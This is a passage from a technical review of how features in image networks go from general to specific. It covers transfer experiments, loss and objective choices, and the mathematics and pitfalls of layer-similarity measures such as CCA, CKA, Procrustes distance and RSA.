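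They suggest that the network lacked the capacity to memorise every altered version separately, so it had to learn what the versions of a picture have in common. Nearly the whole network then learned useful features, although the labels were still meaningless. But the alterations contain some information about categories, because the person who chose them knew that a cropped or recoloured cat is still a cat. Maennel and colleagues left them out of their experiments because such alterations act as a weak form of supervision.

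### Learning from one photograph

In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) replaced ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures with the same number of crops from one large photograph, rotated, rescaled and recoloured at random. They trained AlexNet, with batch normalisation added, using three methods that need no labels. One of these, DeepCluster, repeatedly groups the pictures by the activity they produce in the network and trains the network to predict each picture's group. Linear probes on ImageNet's 1,000 categories gave the following accuracies for networks trained with DeepCluster, trained with labels, and untrained.

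| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6% | 17.1% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| One photograph, no labels | 20.7% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| 1.28 million pictures, no labels | 18.0% | 32.5% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 30.6% |
| 1.28 million pictures with labels | 19.3% | 36.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

Training DeepCluster on a million extra pictures instead of just one added almost nothing in the first two layers, but nearly 10 points by layer five. The choice of photograph mattered little, since a less cluttered one, with large areas of sky and sea, did only slightly worse at most layers. Randomly altering the copies of the picture was essential. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a network trained on unaltered copies of a single picture did hardly better than one with random weights, and rescaling was the most useful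 alteration.

Asano and colleagues conclude that a network can learn its first few layers from one image as well as from millions of labelled images. Their results support this for layer one, but at layer two the network trained with labels was almost 5 points ahead. In a stricter test, they froze the first two layers learned from one photograph and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet with labels. It reached 52.5% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for random frozen layers and 59.4% for full training with labels. The layers learned from the photograph therefore provided about three-fifths of the accuracy that full training gained over random frozen layers. When the two layers were allowed to keep learning, the network matched full training with labels.

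Training with labels gave higher probe accuracy than training without them, by 1.3 points at layer one and 19.9 at layer five. Some of the gap at layer five arises because the probes sorted pictures into the same categories that the labelled network had trained on. The gap also reflects the methods of the time. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) tested a vision transformer trained with DINO, a more recent method that uses no labels, and a linear probe on its last layer reached 77.8% accuracy. That is about as accurate as the ResNet-50s that Kornblith and colleagues trained with labels, although the network designs differ. So late layers can also learn to tell categories apart without labels, but they need far more varied pictures than early layers do.

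### How the choice of pictures matters

If early layers reflect the statistics of their training pictures, unusual pictures should give unusual early features. Venkatesan, Gattupalli and Li (2016), in *Neural Dataset Generality*, compared datasets by training a network on one, freezing some of its layers and retraining the remaining ones on another. They define the generality of dataset $D_i$ with respect to $D_j$ as

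$$g_k(D_i, D_j) = \frac{\Psi_k(D_j \mid D_i)}{\Psi(D_j \mid r)},$$

where $\Psi_k(D_j \mid D_i)$ is the accuracy on $D_j$ after training on $D_i$ and retraining only the top $k$ layers and the classifier, and $\Psi(D_j \mid r)$ is the accuracy on $D_j$ from a random start. A value above 1 means that the borrowed layers did better than layers trained only on the target.

Among the character datasets, MNIST, which contains plain handwritten digits, was the most specific. Networks trained on any of the other sets worked well on it. Layers trained on English characters or house numbers also worked better on Kannada, an Indian script, than layers trained on Kannada itself. Venkatesan and colleagues suggest this is because Kannada letters are mostly curves and so provide fewer kinds of stroke to learn from.

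The size of the training sets is at least as likely an explanation. The Kannada set had 5,694 training pictures for 100 characters, while one of the larger sets had 271,220 for 62. The same problem affects their comparison of photographs, in which CIFAR-10 was more general than Caltech-101 in the lower layers and slightly less general in the higher ones. Venkatesan and colleagues attribute the lower-layer result to greater variety within CIFAR-10's categories, but their CIFAR-10 training set was also about eight times as large as their Caltech-101 set.

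A clear example of an unusual first layer comes from colonoscopy, where a network was trained to judge whether a video frame was good enough for a diagnosis. Its first layer learned blobs and detectors of dark colours, while a network trained on Caltech-101 learned more structured shapes. Neither dataset's features transferred well to the other. The colonoscopy filters responded to changes in brightness, which often determine whether a frame is usable. The experiment shows that a first layer doesn't always learn the familiar edge detectors, but it can't separate the effect of the images from that of the task, because both were unusual.

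### Changing the loss function

Kornblith and colleagues changed only the loss function, keeping the same pictures and labels. Seven of their eight alternatives to the standard softmax loss raised ImageNet accuracy by a small but reliable amount, and all eight separated the classes more. Squared error transferred worse than softmax, and so did cosine softmax, which gained 0.9 points on ImageNet but lost 12.6 on food and 23.6 on car models.

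Cosine softmax also allows a more precise test, because one number in it controls how far apart the classes have to be. The score for class $k$ is

$$z_k = \frac{\cos(x, w_k)}{\tau} + b_k,$$

where $x$ is the activity of the layer below the output, $w_k$ holds the class's weights, $b_k$ is a fixed offset and $\tau$ is called the temperature. Suppose the offsets are equal and the 999 wrong classes all have the same score. To give the right class a probability of one half, its score has to be higher by $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$, so its cosine has to be higher by $6.9\tau$. This is about 0.07 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.55 at 0.08. A higher temperature therefore forces the network to pull pictures of a class much closer together before it can be confident.

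| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 73.4% | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 72.1% | 58.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 66.0% | 45.1% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 53.7% | 25.7% |

Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy didn't change, but accuracy at classifying car models fell by almost 20 points. Better performance on the source task therefore can't explain this loss, though greater class separation probably does.

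To see which layers had changed, Kornblith and colleagues compared 18 ResNet-50s, two for each loss, using centered kernel alignment, which is high when two layers represent the same pairs of pictures as similar. As a control, they compared networks trained with the same loss from different seeds. Up to about block 13 of 16, networks with different losses were roughly as similar as networks with the same loss, but after that they were clearly less similar. The share of active units also depended little on the loss in the first three of the four stages, but in the layer below the output it was 92.8% for the standard loss and under 25% for three of the alternatives.

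Fine-tuning the whole network on the new tasks removed most of the differences in accuracy between the losses. Average accuracy was 86.2% for the standard loss and between 85.1% and 86.4% for the others. We would expect this if the choice of loss mainly affects late layers, because those layers change most during fine-tuning.

Together with the random-label and single-photograph results, this suggests that features usually go from general to specific because early layers can learn most of their features from the statistics of images, while the objective has its strongest effect near the output. But the nine losses are only a mild test of the objective's effect, since they all reward the same labels for the same images.

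### Changing the objective itself

Shekhar and colleagues compared objectives that differ much more, using three vision transformers of the same size, all trained on ImageNet without labels. Two of the methods, DINO and MoCo-v3, train the network to represent altered versions of a picture in the same way. The third, MAE, trains it to fill in the pixels of hidden patches.

DINO and MoCo-v3 produced very similar representations until the last three of the 12 blocks, much as different losses did in ResNets. MAE's representations differed from both from early on, and its first quarter resembled the whole first half of the other two networks. MoCo-v3's layers became steadily better with depth at grouping pictures by category, while MAE's started to fall behind after the third block. In the parts of each block that pass information between patches, the early and middle layers of MoCo-v3 resembled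 no layer of MAE.

MAE hides patches of a picture, while DINO and MoCo-v3 show the network whole views, so the hidden patches might have caused this difference instead of the objective. Shekhar and colleagues therefore looked at a fourth method, MSN, which hides patches but teaches the network to match different views. MSN resembled DINO and MoCo-v3 more than MAE, so the objective is the more likely cause.

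The objective can therefore affect layers far below the output. MAE is also unusual in having a second network, the decoder, which turns its representation back into pixels and is discarded after training. The layer that researchers treat as MAE's last was in the middle of the system during training, so training did not require its features to be ready for classification. Linear probes on that layer reached 67.7% accuracy, and adding the activity of all the earlier layers raised this to 70.1%. The same addition slightly lowered accuracy for DINO and MoCo-v3.

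The networks in these experiments are all small by the standards of 2026, and none was trained on more than ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues caution that larger datasets with more categories might weaken the conflict between source accuracy and transfer. We can't infer from these experiments how early the objective starts to matter in networks with billions of parameters that learn from captioned pictures.

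### Training on two tasks at once

A late layer may be specific to one task because the network was never trained on another. Dobs, Kell and colleagues (2019), in *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?*, tested this by training VGG16 to recognise 1,000 people's faces and 600 of ImageNet's categories. They first trained a separate network for each task and checked how well a simple classifier could use the layer below the output to sort ten new faces or ten new kinds of object. The late features of these single-task networks were clearly specific. The classifier was 88% accurate on objects and 65% on faces with the object network's features, and 50% accurate on objects and 100% on faces with the face network's.

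They then trained networks on both tasks together. In each network, the tasks shared the layers up to a branching point, and each task had its own copy of the layers above it. They tried seven branching points, from the first pooling layer (where the maps shrink) to the last layer before the output, to see how much of the network the tasks could share.

Sharing all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, including 10 of the 13 convolutional layers, caused no significant loss in accuracy. Sharing layers up to the fifth pooling layer or beyond caused a significant but small loss. When the tasks shared every layer except the output, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 55.4% on objects and from 94.6% to 94.0% on faces.

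Part of this small loss may arise because a network that branches late has fewer units in total than one that branches early, rather than because features conflict. Dobs and colleagues estimated their margins of error by resampling pictures and categories, which doesn't show how much accuracy would vary if they trained the same network again from another seed. That variation could easily be as large as the half-point difference on faces.

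There may be almost no loss because the network uses the same late features for faces and objects, or because it sets aside some units for each task within the layers they share. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) later found evidence for the second explanation. The network separated faces from objects internally, although nothing in its design required it to. It separated other kinds of object to varying degrees. A late layer can therefore support two tasks while many of its units are specific to one of them, and a single accuracy figure for the whole layer would not show this.

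## How the similarity of two networks' layers is computed

Accuracy on a task shows how useful a layer is, but not whether two networks have learned the same features. To compare the features, researchers show both networks the same pictures and calculate a similarity measure, a single number for how alike the activity of two layers is. Each measure counts some differences between the layers and ignores others, so two measures can give very different results for the same pair.

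### Two tables with no shared order

Suppose both networks process the same $n$ pictures. Let the table $X$ be the representation of a layer with $p_1$ units in the first network, and let $Y$ be that of a layer with $p_2$ units in the second. The rows of the two tables correspond, but the columns don't, because the order of the units depends on the seed. Subtracting one table from the other therefore wouldn't measure how similar the layers are.

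Most measures start by subtracting each column's average, so that every unit's activity averages zero over the pictures. The formulas below assume this step.

Convolutional layers require a further choice, because each channel has an output at every position in the picture. A researcher can flatten the layer, giving every combination of channel and position its own column. But Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) show in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that a measure can then treat a layer as unchanged after its positions are scrambled. They prefer to keep one column per channel and give each position in each picture its own row. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, keep only the centre position of each channel. A layer with 16 channels and 32×32 positions has 16,384 columns when flattened and 16 with either alternative.

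### Matching units and rotating them

The strictest measures pair up individual units. *Convergent Learning* computes the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, then pairs them in two ways. In the looser version, each unit gets the partner it correlates with best, even if several units share that partner. In the strict version, no two units share a partner, and the pairs are chosen to maximize the total correlation. Strict pairing can understate similarity. If one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, the sixth unit gets an almost unrelated partner, even if the five together contain everything the six do. A later variant, soft matching, can divide a unit among several partners, so it also works for layers of different widths.

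Both versions also give a low score when the same information is spread differently over the units. Suppose one network has two units that respond to horizontal and vertical changes in brightness, and a second network has two that respond to changes along the diagonals. Either pair's responses can be calculated exactly from the other's. But if the horizontal and vertical changes are uncorrelated and equally strong, each unit's correlation with its partner in the other network is only $\cos 45^\circ \approx 0.71$.

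The Procrustes distance ignores this kind of difference. It uses the rotation (or reflection) $Q$ that brings one table as close as possible to the other, as Guth and Ménard did before comparing weights:

$$d^2 = \min_Q \|X - YQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|Y^\top X\|_*.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space along each of its main directions. If the layers have different widths, the researcher adds columns of zeros to the narrower layer's table. In the brightness example, a 45° rotation reduces the distance to zero. Rotations leave the distances between pictures unchanged, so the Procrustes distance depends on how a layer arranges the pictures, not on which units produce that arrangement. It also depends on the overall scale of the activity,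 unless the researcher first scales both tables to the same size.

Measures that ignore rotations can miss agreement between individual units. Kapoor and colleagues matched the units of networks trained from different seeds, then randomly rotated the activity of one network and matched them again. In ResNet-18, the matching scores ranged from 0.202 to 0.721 across layers before the rotation and from 0.154 to 0.581 after it. If each network's units were arbitrary mixtures of the layer's directions, the rotation would make little difference. So some features belong to single units in both networks, which the Procrustes distance can't detect because it ignores rotations.

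### Allowing any linear change

Linear regression allows more flexible matches. It predicts each unit in $X$ from a weighted sum of the units in $Y$, and the score is the share of the variation in $X$ that it predicts:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \|X - YB\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

Any invertible (undoable) linear change to $Y$, such as stretching some directions or mixing units, leaves the score the same because the weights $B$ can compensate. The same change to $X$ can alter the score because it changes how much each direction contributes to the variation to be predicted. The score also depends on which network is the predictor. A layer that contains all the directions of another layer and many more can predict it perfectly, but the smaller layer can't perfectly predict the larger one.

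Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two layers alike. It finds a weighted sum of the units in $X$ and a weighted sum of the units in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible over the pictures. This gives the first correlation, $\rho_1$. It then finds the next best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. If $X$ is the narrower layer, mean squared CCA is

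$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1} \rho_i^2.$$

Some researchers average the correlations without squaring them. Both versions weight every pair of directions equally, whether the pair accounts for half of a layer's variation or a thousandth. Mean squared CCA therefore doesn't change when either layer undergoes an invertible linear transformation.

There is a good argument for ignoring such changes, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, attribute to earlier work by Raghu and colleagues. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of its input. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes the activity from $X$ to $XA$, changing the next layer's weights from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$ gives

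$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW,$$

so the network's output stays the same.

Kornblith and colleagues reply that such changes affect training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first from the directions in which its input varies most, so shrinking a direction makes it harder to learn from. They also found that the directions of greatest variation are similar across networks trained from different seeds. They therefore argue that a measure should ignore rotations and overall scale but not other linear changes. Which argument matters more depends on what the measure is used for. The size of a direction doesn't affect what the next layer could compute with suitable weights, but it can determine whether a new classifier learns to use that direction.

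Two variants of CCA give less weight to directions that account for little of a layer's activity. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) removes the directions with the least variance before applying CCA, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos and colleagues introduced, gives more weight to correlations that account for more of one layer's activity.

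### Comparing pictures instead of units

Researchers can compare two networks' layers without matching units by using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each network, they make a table with one row and one column per picture, in which each entry records how differently the network responds to two pictures. The two tables have the same size and order however many units the layers have, so they can be compared directly. *Representational geometry* describes how RSA can compare a brain region with a computer model without a map from neurons to units. The usual version compares only the order of the differences, so two representations are similar if they rank pairs of inputs in the same order, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains.

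Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the table $XX^\top$ instead of distances. To get the entry for two pictures, it multiplies each unit's responses to them and adds up the products. Linear CKA, the most common version, is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is proportional to the covariance between a unit in one network and a unit in the other. Comparing all pairs of pictures is therefore equivalent to comparing all pairs of units across the two networks. The denominator cancels the overall scale, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either layer doesn't change the score.

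*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that linear CKA is the same as RSA with squared distances if RSA first centres the distance tables, so that their rows and columns average zero, and then compares the centred tables by the cosine of the angle between them.

The centring matters, as a case with three pictures and one unit per network shows. Suppose the first unit's responses are −1, 0 and 1, and the second's are 1, −2 and 1. They are uncorrelated, so CKA is zero. The squared distances between the three pairs of pictures are 1, 4 and 1 in the first network, and 9, 0 and 9 in the second. Without centring, the cosine between these two lists is

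$$\frac{1\cdot 9 + 4\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 9}{\sqrt{18}\,\sqrt{162}} = \frac{18}{54} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Distances are never negative, so even unrelated representations tend to get a positive score. Williams reports that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives a score below one third.

These measures are also related to linear probes. Williams and colleagues (2024) showed that CKA and CCA can both be understood as the average agreement, over a range of tasks, between the best linear read-outs from the two layers.

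Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey about thirty measures and list which changes do not affect each one. The list below covers the main measures discussed here.

| Measure | Order of units | Rotation | Overall scale | Any invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching by correlation | ignored | counted | ignored | counted |
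| Procrustes distance | ignored | ignored | counted, unless the tables are rescaled | counted |
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | ignored | counted |
| RSA with ranked Euclidean distances | ignored | ignored | ignored | counted |
| Linear regression | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored for the predictor only |
| Mean squared CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |

### How variance affects the score

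Kornblith and colleagues rewrote CCA and CKA in a form that makes the difference between them easy to see. Each layer has a set of main directions, along which its activity varies independently. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be proportional to the variance of the first layer along its $i$th direction, and let $u_X^i$ be the list of the pictures' positions along that direction, scaled to length one. Use $\lambda_Y^j$ and $u_Y^j$ for the second layer. Then

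$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j} \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2,$$

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j\, \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

The term $\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2$ is the squared correlation between two directions, one from each network. Both measures add up these terms, but CKA first multiplies each one by the variances of its two directions.

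For example, suppose two networks each have two directions, with variances 9 and 1. They share the large direction, and their small directions are unrelated to anything in the other network. The only term that isn't zero comes from the large directions, so

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{9 \times 9}{\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{81}{82} \approx 0.99, \qquad R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1 + 0}{2} = 0.5.$$

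If they share only the small direction instead, CKA falls to $1/82$, or about 0.01, while mean squared CCA is still 0.5.

Very different layers can also get the same CKA score. Suppose each network again has the shared direction with variance 9, but now has 100 unrelated directions with variance 0.1 each. The squares of these variances add to 1, so CKA is still 81/82, even though the unrelated directions now account for more than half of the variance (10 of 19 units). The table compares all three cases. Its Procrustes row gives $\|Y^\top X\|_*$ after scaling $X$ and $Y$ to size one, so that 1 is a perfect fit.

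| Measure | Large direction shared, one small one unrelated | Small direction shared, large one unrelated | Large direction shared, 100 small ones unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Linear regression | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA score near one guarantees high Procrustes and regression scores, but a high regression score doesn't guarantee a high CKA score. When a layer has many small directions, CKA may have to be extremely close to one for the first guarantee to hold, as the last column shows.

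Small directions can matter for a task. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took the last layer of BERT, a language network, and removed its directions one by one, starting with the smallest. They compared each reduced layer with the original and noted when the difference exceeded the usual difference between two seeds. Measured by CKA, the difference passed this threshold only after they had removed 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe that classified sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The Procrustes distance passed the threshold at about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when it was 75%. Two deep layers can therefore have high CKA and still differ in ways that affect how well a classifier can use them.

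Which directions have a large variance also depends on the pictures. A direction that separates dog breeds has a large variance if half the pictures show dogs, and almost none if they all show furniture. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) measured how much such choices matter when comparing representations of speech. Trained networks represented vowels better than simpler descriptions of the sound did, by 0.0545, but changing which vowels were compared, without changing how many, moved this gap by 0.146 on average. The effect may differ in size for pictures, but no similarity measure can correct for an unsuitable set of them.

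### More units than pictures

CCA has a more basic problem when a layer has many units. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a measure ignores all invertible linear changes, it can't distinguish between representations with at least as many units as there are pictures. More exactly, let $X$ and $Y$ be two tables with $n$ rows and $p \ge n$ columns, in which no picture's row is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any third table $Z$, the measure $s$ gives

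$$s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).$$

To see why, consider three pictures and three units. If the table's rows are linearly independent, some weighted sum of the units equals 1 for the first picture and 0 for the other two, and similar sums exist for the second and third pictures. An invertible linear change therefore turns any such table into the same table of ones and zeros, so some invertible $A$ turns $X$ into $Y$. A measure unaffected by $A$ must give $Y$ the same score against $X$ as it gives $X$ against itself. For CCA, this is a perfect score, even if one network is trained and the other is random.

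This can easily happen in image networks. The layer above with 16,384 columns has more units than CIFAR-10 has test pictures (10,000). Linear regression has the same problem when the layer used as the predictor has too many units, because it can then fit any target exactly. Kapoor and colleagues guard against this by testing each fit on pictures that weren't used to make it. CKA and the Procrustes distance can still distinguish between representations when units outnumber pictures, because they take the size of each direction into account, but having few pictures can bias them too.

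### The layer-matching check

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check for choosing between similarity measures. If two networks have the same design and differ only in their random seeds, layer four of the first should be more similar to layer four of the second than to any other layer of the second. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested this for every layer except the output layer, in every pair of networks.

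| Measure | Corresponding layer is the most similar |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Numerator of linear CKA alone | 22.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Guessing would be right about one time in nine, so most versions of CCA did little or no better than chance. The numerator of CKA did poorly on its own, so CKA needs the division that cancels overall scale. Without it, a layer with large activity can look similar to every other layer.

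The mean correlation did far worse than guessing, which suggests that it was biased toward the wrong layers. Layer width is a likely reason. A wider layer offers more weighted sums to choose from, so it is easier to find one that happens to correlate with another layer.

Results from other networks support this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the check on ten transformer translation networks, whose layers all have the same width, and every measure did much better than chance. Depending on where in each layer they took the activity, mean squared CCA found the corresponding layer 87.8% to 95.3% of the time, and linear CKA 73.6% to 95.6%. CKA therefore does much better than the other measures on this check for convolutional networks with layers of very different widths, but not for networks in general.

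The check also assumes that corresponding layers are the most alike. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) makes a similar assumption because probes on corresponding layers reach very similar accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues found, using both the Procrustes distance and soft matching, that layers correspond in a consistent order even between convolutional networks of different designs. The assumption is therefore plausible for networks that differ only in their seeds.

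Ding and colleagues started from the same assumption but concluded that it needed refining, because the seed has some effect on the accuracy of a probe trained on a layer. A measure that showed no difference between seeds would miss this effect. They instead tested whether layers that are further apart by a given measure also differ more in probe accuracy. The Procrustes distance did consistently well in their tests, while CCA and CKA each had weaknesses.

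The check has a more serious limitation when the question is whether networks diverge at depth. It depends only on which layer gets the highest score, so a measure can pass even if corresponding layers have little in common, as long as they have even less in common with other layers. If two networks did learn different features in their deep layers, an accurate measure might fail the check there. Choosing a measure by this check therefore favours measures that give corresponding layers high similarity scores, whether or not the layers are similar.

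## What the measurements show at each depth

Most layer-by-layer comparisons use networks that differ only in their random seed, so any disagreement between them comes from chance in training. A few compare networks trained on different pictures or categories. In these, as in Magill and colleagues' experiment, disagreement is evidence that a layer is specific to its training data only if it exceeds the disagreement between networks that differ only in seed.

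### Looking for matching units

Yixuan Li and colleagues made one of the earliest such comparisons in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four AlexNet networks on ImageNet from different seeds, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. They then paired each unit with the unit it correlated with most strongly in the same layer of another network.

| Convolutional layer | Units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
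|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

In the first layer, the correlations ran from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst, so the two networks shared some features almost exactly but not others. Li and colleagues repeated the search with mutual information, which detects relationships that correlation can miss, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. Li and colleagues describe layers one and five as the best matched, but layer five did worse than every layer except the fourth by the count in the table, so the matching only partly recovers after layer four.

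They suggest that the poor matches in the middle layers may be related to the fragile co-adaptation in the 2014 transfer experiment, where freezing layers did the most damage at layers four and five. Both findings would make sense if neighbouring middle layers can settle on many different joint arrangements, because different seeds would then learn different arrangements and retraining would have trouble recovering a particular one. Nobody has tested this directly in these networks.

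A unit with no single match in the other network may still correspond to several of its units together. Li and colleagues therefore trained a map that predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units. An average of 4.7 units was enough in layer one, and 2.5 in layer two. The prediction error rose from 0.170 in layer one to 0.372 in layer two and 0.484 in layer five, and it did not fall after layer four. Li and colleagues couldn't explain why the map worked so poorly from layer three upwards, and it may not have trained properly. Adding a small penalty on its weights reduced the error in all five layers, so training without the penalty had not found the best weights.

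Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, used a stricter test. They looked for the largest group of units in each of two networks such that a weighted sum of the units in either group can closely reproduce every unit in the other. They started with all the units, removed any that the other group couldn't reproduce within a fixed error, and repeated this until there were none left to remove. They tested VGG and ResNet designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with five seeds each. In most convolutional layers, almost no units remained. More remained near the input and, in some networks, near the output.

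They attribute the agreement near the output to the labels. Two accurate networks must produce nearly the same outputs, so the layers just below must also agree, at least after a linear transformation. VGG16 on ImageNet showed no such agreement, which they attribute to its relatively low accuracy. They argue that the possible features near the input are limited anyway, because each filter there has so few weights.

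The near-zero scores overstate how different the networks are. If the permitted error is half the size of a unit's activity, the other group has to account for three-quarters of that unit's squared activity. So a unit can count as unmatched even if its activity can be predicted fairly well from the other network. Removing it also makes the remaining units harder to reproduce, so one removal can lead to others. Wang and colleagues do not settle whether the networks had learned different representations or whether their measure was unsuitable.

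### Comparing whole layers

Measures that compare whole layers can register partial similarity, so they show a more gradual change with depth. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compared a ResNet with a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that the lower layers were noticeably similar and the higher ones progressively less so. The two networks differed in design as well as seed, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the seed alone. Morcos and colleagues compared networks of the same design and still found clear differences between seeds in the later layers.

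How much networks trained from different seeds differ depends partly on their width. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks with between a quarter and seven times the usual number of channels, and the wider ones were much more similar to each other. Kornblith and colleagues found the same with CKA, and reported that early layers needed fewer channels than later ones before their similarity stopped rising. Some of the differences at depth may therefore arise because ordinary networks are too narrow for their later layers to converge. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects how similar networks are. When Morcos and colleagues compared the eighth layer of 200 networks, they found five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates.

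Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, measured the effect of the seed more thoroughly. They were concerned that neuroscientists often compare the brain with a single trained network, whose features might depend on its seed. They trained two small convolutional networks, the nine-layer All-CNN-C and the seven-layer All-CNN-7, on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds each. Accuracy varied by less than two percentage points between seeds of the same design.

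They then applied representational similarity analysis to 1,000 new pictures, 100 from each category, which gives 499,500 distances between pictures in each layer. They measured how similar two networks were by shared variance, the squared correlation between the networks' distances. The networks were very similar in the first layer, but shared variance fell with depth, to 44% in All-CNN-C and 71% in All-CNN-7. These figures look lower than those in studies that report unsquared correlations, where 44% would be about 0.66 and 71% about 0.84.

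Mehrer and colleagues also trained ten AlexNets on ImageNet and tested them on larger pictures from the same ten categories. Shared variance was lowest, at 62%, in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and rose to 84% in the layer that feeds the classifier.

The size of the fall depends on the distance measure. The 44% figure uses correlation distance, which compares the pattern of activity across units and ignores its overall strength. With Euclidean distance, which also counts differences in strength, shared variance in the same layer was 74%. Agreement fell with depth under every measure tested, but no single percentage describes how much networks trained from two different seeds differ.

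### Categories agree, single pictures don't

To find out what the networks disagreed about, Mehrer and colleagues averaged each network's responses to the 100 pictures of a category in the last layer of All-CNN-C. This gave ten category centres, with 45 distances between them. The variance shared between networks was 0.88 for these distances, compared with 0.44 for the distances between single pictures.

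Two networks might both place cats close to dogs and far from lorries, but arrange the cats differently. One might put a tabby on a sofa near other tabbies, and the other near other cats photographed indoors. When Mehrer and colleagues used only distances between pictures in the same category, agreement between networks fell with depth about as much as it had for all pairs.

Averaging 100 responses removes a lot of random variation, which could raise the agreement between any two sets of averages. But when centres were computed for random groups of pictures instead of real categories, the shared variance was between 0.14 and 0.81 in 95% of cases, below the 0.88 for the real categories, so averaging alone doesn't explain the agreement.

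Mehrer and colleagues suggest that training doesn't constrain how images are arranged within a category. The network has to separate cats from dogs, but its loss hardly changes if two cat images swap places within the cat cluster. Raghu and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that keeping only 25 well-chosen directions of a 512-unit layer preserved nearly all of a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy. The other directions can therefore differ between seeds with little effect on the predicted labels.

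Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different seeds shared only a small part of their representations near the output. In the layer just below the classifier, two CIFAR-10 networks shared about ten directions, the same as the number of categories. But when they computed CKA separately for the pictures in each category, the average was similar to CKA for all the pictures together. It should have been much lower if the networks shared only information about the categories. The networks in this test were very similar to All-CNN-C, so the measure probably accounts for much of the difference. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, and networks trained from different seeds may share the largest variations within a category while differing in many smaller ones.

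If training does not fix how pictures are arranged within each category, adding constraints should make networks trained from different seeds more similar. Mehrer and colleagues found that dropout with a probability of 0.6 raised shared variance in the last layer of All-CNN-C from 44% to 65%. They attribute this partly to tighter clusters, since pictures close to their category's centre have less room to differ. At a probability of 0.8, the centres were less consistent across seeds and overall consistency declined.

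Language can also constrain the features a network learns. *TextTeacher* (2026) compares training methods on ViT-S, a small vision transformer, using three random seeds per method. With ordinary training, the early layers were similar across seeds, but the deeper ones varied substantially. Adding a language-based training objective made the deeper layers more similar. Three seeds is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if category labels alone don't fully determine the later layers.

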